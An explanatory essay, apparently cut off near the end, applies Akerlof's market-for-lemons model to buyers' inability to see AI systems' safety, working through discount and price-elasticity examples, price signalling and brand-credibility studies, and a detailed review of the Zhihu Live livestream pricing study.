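# Hidden safety in AI markets: the lemons problem and whether trying a system reduces buyers' discount

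## What is a market for lemons, and what about an AI system can a buyer not see?

In a market for lemons, sellers know how good their products are and buyers do not. "Lemon" is American slang for a defective car, and the economist George Akerlof made it a technical term in a 1970 paper on used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will pay only what an average car is worth to them. Owners of good cars may find that price too low and keep their cars, which lowers the average quality of the cars for sale and pushes the price down again. Economists call this process adverse selection. Akerlof shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics for work on such markets, and economists now use the idea to study insurance, credit and hiring.

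The same analysis may apply to AI systems. A company that builds a chatbot, or an AI agent that carries out tasks on a customer's computer, can test it for harmful behaviour for months before release, while the customer sees only a price, a demonstration and some claims. If customers cannot tell a safe system from an unsafe one, they may pay less for both, and a company may never recover the money it spent on safety. Letting customers try the system before they pay might help, depending on which features a trial can reveal, which stay hidden, and from whom.

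### Akerlof's used cars

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, proposed that a car loses so much of its price as soon as it leaves the showroom because sellers of used cars know more about them than buyers do. The usual explanation was the joy of owning a new car. Someone who has driven a car for a while has a good idea whether it is a lemon, meaning a bad car, but the next buyer does not. Because buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones, both must sell at the same price. Owners of good cars cannot get what their cars are worth, so they tend to keep them, and most of the cars on sale are lemons.

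When cars come in only two grades, the lemons still sell, but Akerlof used a small model to prove that with many grades the whole market can disappear. In his model, there are N cars whose quality q is spread evenly from 0 to 2, so the average quality is 1. An owner values a car at q and a buyer values it at 1.5q, so if everybody could see q, every car would be sold, provided the buyers had enough money.

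Now suppose that only the owners can see q. At any price p up to 2, owners sell if their car is worth less to them than p, so the cars on offer have quality between 0 and p, and their average quality is p/2. A car drawn from that group is worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer, so buyers refuse to pay p. At prices above 2, every owner is willing to sell, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer, so buyers still refuse and no cars sell at any price.

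Suppose the price starts at 1.5, which is what the average car is worth to a buyer. At that price, owners of the best quarter of the cars withdraw, and the average remaining car is worth 1.125 to a buyer. When the price falls to 1.125, more owners withdraw, and the average remaining car is worth about 0.84. Each round lowers the price by another quarter, so it never settles above zero.

The collapse depends on whether the gains from trade are large enough to outweigh buyers' doubts about quality. If buyers valued a car at more than twice what its owner did, rather than one and a half times, every owner would sell at a price of 2 and every buyer would gladly pay it, even though quality would be just as hidden.

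Ignorance alone does not stop trade either. Akerlof also worked out the case in which owners and buyers have the same estimate of each car's quality, whether or not that estimate is accurate. They then trade at a price between 1 and 1.5 per unit of expected quality, and if the buyers have enough money, the N cars produce a total gain of N/2. The lemons problem arises because one side knows more than the other, so it matters whether AI developers know how safe their own systems are.

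### A discount is not a collapse

People have mistaken the paper's famous no-trade result for its whole argument since before it was published. Three journals rejected the paper. Akerlof (2003), in *Writing the "The Market for 'Lemons'"*, recalled that the referees for one of them objected that if the paper was correct, no goods could be traded at all. Akerlof calls this an exaggeration of the paper's claim, which was that hidden quality could shrink a market, "possibly even to the point of collapse". Akerlof (2001), in the Nobel *Banquet speech*, likewise described total collapse as the extreme case.

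The difference is easy to see with just two grades. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the background paper for the prize, sets out such a version in algebra, which can be applied to AI systems using round numbers. Suppose a buyer's willingness to pay, the highest price at which they would still buy, is 100 for a system known to be safe and 40 for one known to be unsafe. Buyers know that half of the systems on the market are safe, but they cannot tell which half.

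Such a buyer will pay 70, the average of 100 and 40. (A buyer who dislikes risk will pay somewhat less.) The discount is 30, the difference between what the buyer would pay for a system known to be safe and what the buyer pays for one when they can't tell whether it is safe.

What happens next turns on the cost of supplying a safe system. Assume that an unsafe one costs 20.

Suppose a safe system costs 80 to supply. At a price of 70, its seller would lose 10 on every sale, so the seller leaves the market. Buyers realize that only unsafe systems remain, and the price falls to 40. Nobody is cheated at that price, since an unsafe system is worth 40, but buyers can no longer get a safe system, even though they would have paid 100 for one, more than the 80 it costs to supply.

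Suppose instead that a safe system costs its seller 60. At a price of 70, the seller makes 10 on each sale. It would make 40 if buyers could see what they were getting, but it still makes a profit, so it stays in the market. Safe and unsafe systems both sell at 70, and the only remaining effect is the discount on safe ones.

| | Safe system costs 80 | Safe system costs 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Price while buyers expect half to be safe | 70 | 70 |
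| Safe seller's result per sale at that price | loss of 10 | profit of 10 |
| What the safe seller does | leaves | stays |
| Final price | 40 | 70 |
| What buyers can get | unsafe systems only | both kinds, unlabelled |

A discount and a market collapse are different outcomes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A safe seller stays in the market as long as the discount is no bigger than the difference between what a safe system is worth to the buyer and what it costs to supply. The discount equals the share of unsafe systems times 60, which is how much more the buyer values a safe system than an unsafe one. If a safe system costs 80 to supply, the safe seller leaves once more than a third of systems are unsafe. If it costs 60, the seller stays until the share passes two thirds.

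Even in the milder outcome, safe sellers subsidize unsafe ones. At a common price of 70, each safe seller gets 30 less than its product is worth and each unsafe seller gets 30 more. A company that could build either kind would also have a reason to build the unsafe one, because it would earn 50 on that and only 10 on a safe system. Akerlof made this point about incentives at the start of the 1970 paper, writing that when buyers judge by an average, the return on good quality goes mostly to the whole group of sellers and very little goes to the one who provided it.

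Early tests of the lemons hypothesis in real markets gave mixed results. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a 1982 study by Eric Bond of second-hand pickup trucks, a market very close to Akerlof's own example, which found no support for the hypothesis. Studies of car insurance gave conflicting results. The academy also gives a reason to be cautious about such null results. Sellers and buyers use guarantees and other ways around hidden quality, and these partly remove the effect that researchers are looking for.

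Recent theory also suggests that total collapse is a special case, though it can happen. In *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons*, Durvasula and Roughgarden (2026) study one seller and one buyer bargaining over an item whose quality affects its value to both. In one of their examples, the item has quality 1 or 2 with equal chance, the seller knows which, and the seller names a price. Sellers of good items must sometimes ask for more than they would like, because sellers of bad items would copy a lower price and buyers would stop treating it as a sign of quality. Some sales fail as a result, but the two sides still realise two thirds of the gains that full information would allow.

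Trade does much worse in another of their examples, where the seller learns only whether quality lies below some low threshold, by receiving a warning if it does. In one equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour from which neither side gains by departing alone), buyers assume that anyone willing to sell has had the warning. They therefore offer so little that only sellers who have had it will sell, which makes the assumption true. If the warning arrives one time in ten, less than 1 percent of the possible gains from trade are realised. Other equilibria of the same example preserve a decent share of the gains, so the collapse comes from buyers' expectations as much as from the facts about quality. Durvasula and Roughgarden prove that, under broad conditions, trade keeps at least a fixed fraction of its possible gains. Their guarantee weakens as the seller's worst private news becomes rarer, which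 matters in any market where the bad news is a rare and serious fault.

### Qualities a buyer can check, and qualities a buyer cannot

In Akerlof's model, each car is either good or bad as a whole. Most products have several qualities, and a buyer can see some of them better than others. Economists classify these qualities by when the buyer learns about them.

The first distinction comes from the economist Phillip Nelson, who separated search qualities from experience qualities in 1970. Nelson's *Advertising as Information* later restated search qualities as those a consumer can determine by inspection before buying, such as the style of a dress, and experience qualities as those the consumer can determine only after purchase, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna. The distinction matters because it determines what keeps a seller honest. A shop gains nothing by lying about the style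 of a dress, since the customer will look at it before buying. A cannery that lies about taste can make the first sale, and the customer's main defence is not to buy again.

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which a buyer cannot reliably judge even after use. They described these qualities as "expensive to judge even after purchase" and impossible for buyers to evaluate in normal use, as quoted by Lantzy, Stewart and Hamilton (2014) in *Credence Services*. A laboratory might still be able to assess such a quality in an afternoon.

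In Lantzy and colleagues' example of a restaurant, the price of a dish is a search quality, its taste is an experience quality, and the claim that the kitchen used organic ingredients is a credence quality. They also found that other customers are of limited help. In 158 online reviews from the Washington area, reviews of doctors and mechanics contained more unsupported claims than reviews of hair stylists, masseuses and house cleaners, as one would expect, since a patient who cannot judge a doctor's knowledge has little evidence about it to pass on to others.

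The term "credence good" has two meanings in the literature, and they fit different parts of an AI product. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) separates them. In the car-repair sense, customers can observe the result but don't know what they needed. A driver can tell that the car runs, but not whether it required a new gearbox. In the organic-food sense, customers know what they want but can observe neither what they got nor its benefit. Dulleck and colleagues mention tuna caught by dolphin-friendly methods. The buyer sees the price before buying the tuna and learns the taste by eating it, but never finds out what happened to the dolphins.

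### Where an AI system's features fall

Price is a search quality. Speed nearly is, since a few minutes with a demonstration will settle it.

Usefulness on one's own tasks is an experience quality. A lawyer can tell whether a system drafts contracts well after a week of using it, but not from a product page. Free tiers and pilots let the buyer use the system before paying, which turns an experience quality into something close to a search quality. This is the best argument for trial use, meaning a buyer's own live interaction with a system before paying or committing.

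Safety is the difficult one. Safety here means how often a system does harm and how severe that harm is. The harm might be leaking a customer's data, giving dangerous advice, or going beyond its instructions. A system that causes a minor nuisance every day may be safer than one that wipes a company's records once a year. The labels "safe" and "unsafe" in the 100 and 40 example therefore stand for two points on a scale.

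Ordinary mistakes are mostly a matter of usefulness. A user who notices that a system has added up a column wrongly learns something about how good it is at sums. But if the system gives a wrong drug dose that looks right, and the user follows it, that is a matter of safety. Anyone who tries a cautious system can see that it declines many requests, but can learn little from this about how often it leaks data.

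Rare harm behaves like a credence quality partly because some of it leaves no sign that the user would notice. A leaked file is still in its folder, and bad medical advice reads much like good advice to someone who doesn't know the answer. Other harm would be obvious, but it is so rare that an ordinary user will probably never encounter it, and a month without problems looks the same whether the system is safe or not. AI systems differ a little from the tuna here, because the buyer may discover a failure after it happens, but can hardly ever confirm that a system is free of them.

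Sellers can also prepare for a trial. In the banquet speech, Akerlof listed some old tricks of horse traders, who would put a live eel down a tired nag's throat to make it frisky and give a nervous stallion a bucket of beer to make it mellow. A buyer who tried one of these horses in the ring was misled about its usual behavior.

Writers on AI markets sort the features in much the same way. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, list reliability, safety and fairness among the qualities that the complexity of AI systems hides from users, and note that users often cannot verify quality before or after use. *ForgeSystem* (2026), a design in which AI agents produce artefacts to order, applies the three-way split to those artefacts. It adds that wider testing and longer observation cost money, so buyers cannot be expected to check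 every attribute themselves.

An AI system that gives expert advice is also a credence good, like car repair. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), an experimental study of markets for expert services, cites consumer reports that 62 to 74 percent of younger American adults use generative AI to manage their finances. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to refinance a loan can see the monthly payment afterwards, but it is much harder to tell whether refinancing was the right decision.

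### Who is buying, and what they can inspect

Consumers have the least information. They can read the price, use the free version, and see the test results the seller chooses to publish. Erlei and colleagues point out that suppliers have reason to publish flattering results and leave out the rest. A consumer can therefore judge the search qualities well and the experience qualities fairly well, but has to take safety on trust.

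Firms can do more. They can run a pilot on their own documents, keep logs of everything an agent does, pay specialists to attack the system, and ask for audit rights in the contract. They usually cannot see the developer's internal records, such as tests that went badly or incidents at other customers. Some developers publish their models' weights (the numbers that training produces), which lets a firm run and test a model as much as it likes, but nobody can tell from the weights how the model will behave in every situation.

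Inspection can be very useful even when it is imperfect. In the earlier case, a safe system costs 80 and its seller leaves the market. If a firm's checks catch two out of three unsafe systems and pass every safe one, three in four of the systems that pass are safe, and the firm will pay 85 for one of them. That is more than the safe seller's cost, so the seller will sell to this firm, at a discount of 15.

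Public bodies buy AI systems much as large firms do, but governments can also make rules for sellers. So far, those rules do not always cover what buyers cannot see. For example, Erlei and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires providers to disclose when people are dealing with an AI system. This disclosure does not tell people how often the system does harm.

Public bodies may also have more to lose from an unsafe system. For a health service, such a system could be worse than none, worth say minus 20 instead of 40. With half the systems unsafe, the service would pay only 40, a discount of 60. The seller whose safe system costs 60 would then not supply the health service, though it would still sell to consumers at 70. To bring that seller back, the health service would have to reduce the share of unsafe systems among those it considers to a third.

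## Does uncertainty about quality make buyers more sensitive to price?

Buyers can become more or less sensitive to price when quality is hidden. Price sensitivity is how many buyers a seller loses by charging a little more. People who cite the lemons problem often confuse an increase in price sensitivity with the discount, in which buyers who cannot judge quality pay less, and with adverse selection, in which sellers of good products leave because of those lower prices.

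Economists measure price sensitivity by price elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity sold when the price rises by one percent. A more negative elasticity means buyers are more sensitive to price. If the elasticity is −0.5, a one percent price rise reduces sales by half a percent, so the seller's revenue goes up. If it is −2, the same rise reduces sales by two percent, so revenue goes down.

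### What Akerlof's model implies about demand

Akerlof's 1970 paper argues that buyers pay less and good sellers leave, but it gives no general result about how strongly buyers react to price (the elasticity of demand). Akerlof assumes that demand for used cars depends on their price and average quality, and that average quality normally falls when the price does. Only the paper's numerical example specifies an elasticity. In that example, buyers spend all their income on cars as long as the cars are worth more to them than they cost, so a group with a total income of Y buys Y/p cars at price p, which gives an elasticity of −1. The same formula holds when everybody can see quality, so in this example hidden quality determines whether buyers buy, but not how elastic their demand is when they do.

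The process that Akerlof describes can even make buyers less sensitive to price. A price cut normally attracts buyers, but if it also drives away the sellers of good products, buyers have reason to expect lower quality from what is still for sale. Stiglitz (1987), in *The Causes and Consequences of The Dependence of Quality on Price*, splits the effect of a price change into a movement along a demand curve, with buyers' beliefs about quality held fixed, and a shift of the whole curve as those beliefs change. If the shift is large enough, a lower price reduces sales.

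This can happen in the earlier example, where buyers value a safe system at 100 and an unsafe one at 40, when a safe system costs 60 to supply and both kinds sell at 70. If the price dropped to 50, sellers of safe systems would lose 10 on every sale and withdraw. Buyers who understood this would value the remaining systems at 40 and refuse to pay 50, so a price cut of 20 would end all sales.

Likewise, in Akerlof's example with many grades of car, average quality falls in proportion to the price, so no price cut makes the cars a good buy.

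Stiglitz also applies this reasoning to wages and loans. An employer may turn down someone who offers to work for less, suspecting that other employers have judged that person to be worth no more. A bank may refuse a borrower who offers to pay a higher interest rate, because the safest borrowers drop out as rates rise.

### How a discount changes elasticity

A discount can make demand more elastic without any change in how buyers think about price. Suppose a product has 100 potential buyers whose willingness to pay is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The number who buy at price P is Q = 100 − P, so 60 buy at a price of 40. Raising the price by one percent, to 40.4, reduces sales by 0.4, or 0.67 percent, so the elasticity is −0.67.

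If these buyers become unsure about quality and each one's willingness to pay falls by 30, demand becomes Q = 70 − P, and only 30 people buy at a price of 40. The same price rise again reduces sales by 0.4, but this is 1.33 percent of 30, so the elasticity is −1.33. Demand is twice as elastic as before because the same drop in sales is a larger share of a smaller total.

This comparison holds the price at 40, but a real seller might change it. If each extra sale costs the seller nothing, the most profitable price is 50 before the discount and 35 after it. The elasticity is −1 at both prices, so the discount would lower the price without changing the elasticity.

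The result also depends on how willingness to pay varies among buyers. Suppose demand is Q = 4,000/P, the same form as in Akerlof's example, so that 100 units sell at a price of 40 and the elasticity is −1. If willingness to pay falls by 30 for every unit, demand becomes Q = 4,000/(P + 30). Sales at 40 drop to 57, but demand is less sensitive to price, with an elasticity of −0.57, because many of the remaining buyers value the product far above its price.

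In general, when uncertainty lowers what every buyer will pay by the same amount, demand becomes more elastic if a one-unit price rise drives away a larger share of buyers at higher prices. With the straight-line demand Q = 100 − P, that share is 1 in 60 at a price of 40 and 1 in 30 at a price of 70. With the curved demand, that share falls from about 1 in 40 to about 1 in 70 at the same two prices.

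Demand can also become more elastic when buyers are willing to pay more. *The impact of advertising on consumer price sensitivity in experience goods markets* (Erdem, Keane and Sun, 2007) cites an argument by Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy that advertising should be presumed to work on marginal consumers, who are nearly indifferent about buying. Raising what these consumers will pay flattens the demand curve, making demand more price-sensitive.

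For example, suppose demand is Q = 100 − P and the price is 40, so 60 people buy. An advertisement then persuades the 20 people who would have paid between 20 and 40 to pay up to 41, and sales rise to 80. Raising the price to 42 would now lose those 20 buyers and two others, more than a quarter of sales. Without the advertisement, it would have lost only two of the 60 buyers. The advertisement makes demand much more elastic even though it lowers nobody's willingness to pay. An elasticity alone, such as one estimated from sales of paid livestreams, therefore cannot show whether buyers are applying a discount.

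### Learning whether a product suits you

Uncertainty can also make buyers willing to pay similar amounts, because people who don't know whether a product will suit them expect roughly the average experience. When they find out, some will pay more than before and others less. Johnson and Myatt (2006), in *On the Simple Economics of Advertising, Marketing, and Product Design*, analyse such changes as rotations of the demand curve.

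Suppose a product has 100 potential buyers and is worth 100 to half of them and 40 to the rest. If nobody knows which group they are in, everybody will pay up to 70. Once they know, half will buy at any price up to 100.

| Price | Sales before buyers learn | Sales after buyers learn |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 100 |
| 41 | 100 | 50 |
| 70 | 100 | 50 |
| 71 | 0 | 50 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

Whether learning about quality makes demand more or less price-sensitive depends on the seller's price. At a price of 70, a small increase loses every buyer if they haven't learned the quality, and none if they have. At 40, a small increase loses no buyers if they haven't learned the quality, and half of them if they have.

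The seller may prefer buyers not to know whether they will like the product. If extra sales cost nothing, the seller earns 7,000 from uninformed buyers at a price of 70, but at most 5,000 from informed buyers, by selling to half of them at 100. If the values were further apart, at 150 and −10, it would earn 7,500 by informing buyers and selling at 150 to the half who liked the product. Johnson and Myatt find that in many settings profits fall and then rise as buyers' values spread out. Buyers' values are close together for mass-market products and far apart for niche ones.

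Learning about a quality that is the same for everyone shifts the demand curve without rotating it, because all buyers' values move together. In the 100 and 40 example, every buyer's value rises from 70 to 100 if they learn that the system is safe, and falls to 40 if they learn that it is unsafe. A lawyer who discovers that a chatbot's writing style suits her firm has learned about fit, but if she discovers that it leaks files, she has learned something that matters to every other customer too.

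Buyers do not always value safety equally, though. The health service considered earlier, which values an unsafe system at minus 20, would pay 40 where a consumer would pay 70. If both learn that the system is safe, both will pay 100 and the gap closes. If both learn that it is unsafe, the gap doubles to 60. News about safety can therefore narrow or widen the gap between buyers' values, depending on whether the news is good or bad.

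### Buyers who dislike risk

A buyer who pays 70 for an even chance of a safe system worth 100 or an unsafe one worth 40 cares only about the average value. Many people would pay less because they dislike the risk. If a buyer would give up 5 to avoid it, they would pay 65. Their discount from the value of a safe system is then 35, of which 30 comes from the chance of getting an unsafe system and 5 from their dislike of risk.

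The customer would deduct the extra 5 even if the developer knew no more than the customer did. Akerlof left this effect out of the 1970 model by assuming that buyers care only about average quality, to isolate the effect of unequal information.

The two parts of the discount also affect sellers differently. At a price of 70, unsafe sellers gain exactly what safe sellers lose. Buyers' dislike of risk lowers the price to 65, which costs both kinds of seller money. A safe seller then gets 35 less than its product is worth, and an unsafe seller gets only 25 more.

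The part of the discount that comes from buyers' dislike of risk is larger when faults are rare and serious. A system that is certain to do harm worth 6 does the same harm on average as one with a one in ten chance of doing harm worth 60, but a buyer who dislikes risk will pay less for the second.

Uncertainty about fit made buyers' values more alike, but uncertainty about safety can make them less alike if some buyers dislike risk more than others. For example, if half of the buyers deduct 20 for risk and the others deduct nothing, the first half will pay 50 and the others 70 for a system that all of them would have bought at 100 if they had known it was safe.

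### When a high price reassures buyers

Buyers who cannot inspect a product sometimes take a high price as a sign of quality. Those who do will react less to a price increase and may distrust a bargain.

*Prices as Signals of Product Quality* (Wolinsky, 1983) shows how this could be rational. In its model, sellers can choose any quality, better quality costs more to produce, and only the seller knows exactly what it has made. Buyers still receive some information about the product without any effort. In one equilibrium, each price corresponds to exactly one level of quality, so buyers can infer quality from price. Each price is higher than the cost of producing that quality, and the mark-up is larger when buyers' information is worse.

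A simplified example shows why the mark-up is necessary. Suppose a safe system costs a seller 60 to supply and an unsafe one costs 20, and the seller can pass off the unsafe system as safe and charge the same price. If the system is unsafe, half of the customers hear about it and don't buy. At a price of 100, an honest seller makes 40 per customer, while a cheat makes 80 from half of them, an average of 40, so cheating brings no gain. At 90, the honest seller makes 30 per customer and the cheat averages 35. A buyer should therefore trust the system priced at 100 and be suspicious of the one at 90.

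The better informed customers are, the lower the price needed to keep sellers honest. If four in five customers would hear about an unsafe system, an honest seller earns as much as a cheat at a price of 70. But if fewer than half would hear about it, an honest seller earns more only at prices above 100, which is more than a safe system is worth to any buyer. Buyers then cannot use price to tell safe systems from unsafe ones. This is a serious limitation for faults that customers rarely discover.

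A high price can also signal quality because it loses sales. In *High and Declining Prices Signal Product Quality* (Bagwell and Riordan, 1991), lost sales hurt sellers of low-quality products more, since their lower costs give them more profit on each sale. At a price of 100 and the same costs as before, each lost sale reduces the safe seller's profit by 40 and the unsafe seller's by 80. The safe seller can therefore charge a price so high that an unsafe seller would not want to copy it. As more buyers become informed about quality, the safe seller needs the signal less and can lower its price.

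This argument holds only if good quality costs the seller more per unit sold. If a developer spends its safety budget on testing before release, and the finished system costs no more to run than an unsafe one, then sellers of safe and unsafe systems lose the same amount from a lost sale, and buyers can learn little about safety from a high price.

### Brand credibility and price sensitivity

Companies can also build a reputation for keeping their promises. Erdem, Swait and Louviere (2002), in *The impact of brand credibility on consumer price sensitivity*, tested whether people care less about price when they find a brand believable. They expected this effect because a credible brand reduces the risk of a bad purchase, saves the buyer some research and may raise the quality the buyer expects. They also noted that, according to earlier research, uncertainty may make buyers who worry about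 quality care less about price and make other buyers care more.

The participants were undergraduates at two large North American universities. Each student rated five brands in each of two product categories on four statements, such as "This brand has a name you can trust". In each category, the student then made 17 choices among the same brands at varying prices, with the option of buying none.

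Erdem and colleagues used "price sensitivity" to mean the weight a buyer gives price when judging a product overall, which differs from elasticity. In all four product categories, students gave price less weight for more credible brands. The researchers measured each rating against the same student's average, so the result does not simply reflect trusting students being less careful with money.

They also estimated the dollar value of one more point of credibility. The table shows the largest difference in this value between low- and high-credibility brands, and how much the value rose with each extra dollar of a brand's price.

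| Product | Students | Largest difference in value | Rise in value per extra dollar of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | 198 | $322 | $1.40 to $1.90 |
| Jeans | 232 | $4.86 | $0.33 to $0.43 |
| Frozen juice | 221 | $0.76 | $0.37 to $0.81 |
| Shampoo | 217 | $0.11 | $0.20 to $0.22 |

The $322 for computers partly reflects their high price, but computers also come first in the last column. This fits the idea that credibility matters most when quality is hard to judge. Students considered computers the hardest of the four products to judge even after a year of use, and Erdem and colleagues mention that a buyer may not learn during a computer's normal life how prone it is to crashing. Shampoo fits less well, because it takes longer to judge than juice but credibility had less effect on it, perhaps because the students were more familiar with buying shampoo.

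The experiment is better evidence about the size of the effect than about its direction. The published estimates use a lognormal distribution, which allows credibility only to reduce the weight on price. Erdem and colleagues also tried a normal distribution, which allows credibility to reduce or increase that weight, but published only the lognormal results after comparing the two statistically. The choices were also survey answers rather than purchases. The experiment varied prices but not credibility, so students who trusted a brand may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

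Calculating a brand's elasticity takes more than a correct estimate of the weight on price. In the simplest version of this kind of model, the elasticity is that weight multiplied by the share of choices that go to something else. With a weight of −7, the elasticity is −5.6 for a brand that wins 20 percent of choices and −3.5 for one that wins 50 percent. A trusted brand may therefore face less elastic demand just because it is popular. Erdem and colleagues similarly point out that strong brands could charge a price premium even if buyers gave price the same weight for every brand.

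In a field experiment in Zambia, better-informed buyers reacted more to price. Ashraf, Jack and Kamenica (2013), in *Information and Subsidies*, tested whether telling households about chlorine, which makes water safer to drink, changed the effect of subsidising it. The 2007 experiment included 487 households, according to Innovations for Poverty Action, which carried it out. Each extra subsidy of 100 Zambian kwacha raised the probability of purchase by 3.4 percentage points among uninformed households and 5.4 among informed ones, according to J-PAL's *The Effect of Information and Subsidies on Chlorine Usage in Zambia*.

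These figures count against any general rule that uncertain buyers react more to price, though they are not elasticities, which would also depend on how many households bought chlorine in the first place. Someone who doubts that a product is useful may not want it even at a low price, and a discount in the shop makes little difference until that doubt is gone.

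## What did the livestream study find, and was live interaction the cause?

Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer website, ran a service called Zhihu Live where users sold talks to one another. A speaker set a price and a date, then gave the talk online in voice, text and picture messages while taking questions from the audience. Anyone who missed the talk could buy the recording at the same price. Early buyers had to judge a talk by its description and the speaker's profile, while later buyers could also read what the audience thought of it.

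Cong, Liu and Manchanda (2021), in *The Role of "Live" in Livestreaming Markets*, used the platform's sales records to measure how strongly buyers reacted to price before and after each talk. In all three versions of the study (July 2021, September 2022 and June 2026), buyers were less price-sensitive after the talk. The researchers attributed this partly to live interaction in the first two versions, but in the third they concluded that live interaction had limited value to buyers on Zhihu.

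### Sales before and after a talk

The 2026 version covers 2,299 talks that 1,165 speakers gave between November 2016 and June 2017. About 614,000 people bought at least one of them, and 77 percent of sales came before the talk.

Cong and colleagues enter each talk in their data twice, once with its sales before the event and once with its sales afterwards. They then fit this equation:

ln(sales) = a + b₁ × Post + b₂ × ln(price) + b₃ × Post × ln(price) + controls

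"Post" is 0 before the talk and 1 after it. Sales and price are both in logarithms, so b₂ is the price elasticity before the talk and b₂ + b₃ is the elasticity afterwards. The most important coefficient is b₃, the change in elasticity. The controls include the talk's subject, rating and date, whether Zhihu advertised it, and the speaker's number of followers and past sales.

An ordinary regression of this kind can mislead if speakers with better talks charge more. Their talks would sell well despite the high price, and buyers would look less price-sensitive than they are. Two features of Zhihu Live reduce this risk. Speakers could not change a price after setting it, so strong early sales could not push it up. Most speakers also gave only one or two talks, and the researchers suspect that many chose their prices more or less arbitrarily. The characteristics in the data explain only 19 percent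 of the variation in prices, which is consistent with that suspicion, but also with speakers basing prices on things they knew about their talks that are not in the data.

The researchers' second approach used an instrument, which is something that affects a talk's sales only through its price. Their instrument was the prices of similar earlier talks. To find these talks, they used a language model to convert each talk's title, description and speaker biography into a list of 40 numbers, so that talks with similar text had similar lists. They then matched each talk with the three most similar talks held at least a week before it went on sale.

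The prices of these matches predicted the new talk's price well, probably because speakers looked at similar talks when deciding what to charge. The prices of very different talks did not predict it. But buyers would have found it hard to compare a new talk with old ones, because past talks were far down the page, could not be searched, and showed a price only when clicked.

| Method | Elasticity before | Elasticity after | Shift |
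|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | −1.151 | −0.822 | 0.329 |
| With the instrument | −1.270 | −0.770 | 0.500 |

The instrument would fail if a subject stayed popular for months, since that could raise both the prices of earlier talks and the sales of the new one. To check for this, the researchers also controlled for the 40 numbers describing each talk's content, and the shift stayed at 0.500.

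Suppose a talk sells 77 tickets beforehand and 23 recordings afterwards, the same split as on Zhihu Live as a whole. The estimates that use the instrument imply that raising the price by 10 percent would lose about nine of the early buyers and fewer than two of the later ones. Revenue from tickets would fall by about 2.5 percent, and revenue from recordings would rise by about 2 percent.

The shift could raise speakers' earnings slightly. Cong and colleagues calculate that speakers who could set two prices would charge 34 yuan on average before the talk and 42 yuan afterwards, instead of 36 yuan throughout, and would earn 2.3 percent more. This assumes that nobody buys earlier or later because of the two prices.

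Cong and colleagues also interpret the lower elasticity as a higher willingness to pay for recordings. The estimates don't establish this, because buyers can be less price-sensitive without being willing to pay more, as in the earlier advertising example.

### How the account of live interaction changed

In the 2021 and 2022 versions, the researchers divided sales into those made before the day of the talk, on the day, and afterwards. They estimated the effect of price using an orthogonal random forest, a machine-learning method that can account for many other influences. They found that buyers became less price-sensitive as the day approached and that demand was inelastic on the day, meaning that a one percent price rise reduced sales by less than one percent. Afterwards, buyers again reacted to price, but less than they had before the talk.

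Live interaction is a plausible explanation because someone who buys on the day of the livestream will soon be able to question the speaker, and may not care much about a few extra yuan. In 2021 the researchers offered it as a likely explanation for what happened on the day, and uncertainty about quality as a likely explanation for the rest of the pattern. In 2022 they wrote that they had shown both to be causes. According to Cong's CV (2024), the journal *Marketing Science* rejected the 2022 version but invited the researchers to submit a new one.

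The 2026 version drops the separate estimate for the day of the talk and compares only before and after. The researchers also estimate the elasticity for each of the four weeks before and after the talk. It is roughly flat before the talk, then jumps and stays roughly flat again. Buyers were more price-sensitive before the talk than after it. The researchers reason that the opposite would have been true if the live session had been the main attraction, because tickets bought before the talk still included it.

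The flat weekly estimates are hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that price sensitivity fell steadily as the day of the livestream approached. They are weaker evidence about the day itself, because the researchers counted its sales as part of the weeks on either side, and the weekly estimates could miss one unusual day. Cong and colleagues no longer report the earlier result for that day, but it has not been refuted.

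Even if demand was inelastic on the day of a talk, live interaction may not have been the reason. Zhihu moved talks up its page as their dates approached, so the people who bought that day may have been buying the first thing they saw.

The 2026 version's reasoning also has a gap. An attractive live session could bring in people who are only just willing to pay, which would make demand before the talk more elastic, as the advertisement did in the earlier example. The 2026 version therefore removes most of the evidence that live interaction mattered on Zhihu, but it doesn't prove that live interaction didn't matter.

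The answer could also be different for other kinds of content. Cong and colleagues contrast their result with earlier research in which viewers preferred live television to delayed broadcasts, which they note concerned sports events and lottery draws, where the outcome is unknown. Most Zhihu talks were lessons, which would be much the same a week later.

Live viewing can also appeal to people for reasons unrelated to quality. McCombs School of Business' *Online Viewers Prefer Livestreams to Recordings* describes five experiments with 3,500 participants, in which people felt more connected to a performer when they knew the performance was live. In one experiment, the researchers showed everyone identical videos and varied whether the videos appeared to be live, so the viewers who thought they were watching live had no more information about the performance than the others.

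People who bought a ticket to a Zhihu talk in advance paid before they could ask the speaker a question. The live interaction was part of what they were buying, so the talk was not a trial that could help them decide whether to buy.

### Early buyers and late buyers

If live interaction did not cause the difference, perhaps different people bought before and after the talk. Early buyers were much more active on Zhihu, with an average of 24 answers and 1,332 followers, compared with 14 answers and 620 followers for later buyers. Active users may know more about the alternatives and be choosier about price.

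To test this, Cong and colleagues split buyers into a more active half and a less active half. Demand elasticity was −1.018 in the first and −0.884 in the second, a gap too small to account for the whole change between the two periods. Elasticity also shifted between the periods within each half, by 0.529 for the more active buyers and 0.399 for the less active. If activity were the whole explanation, there should have been no shift within either half.

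The researchers then looked only at people who had bought some talks in advance and others as recordings. These people were a quarter of buyers and made 62 percent of purchases, and the pattern among them was similar. This rules out the simplest kind of selection, in which bargain hunters always buy early and everyone else buys late. The same person may still treat the two kinds of purchase differently, for example by booking a talk out of curiosity but buying a recording only when they need to know something for work.

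### Did buyers learn about quality?

The other explanation in the 2026 version is that buyers knew more about a talk after it had happened. Audiences left about 78,000 ratings and 30,000 written reviews, or roughly 35 ratings and 13 reviews per talk. Most reviews were about the content and what people had learned from it. One reviewer called a talk "packed with useful information", and another complained that there wasn't much substance to it.

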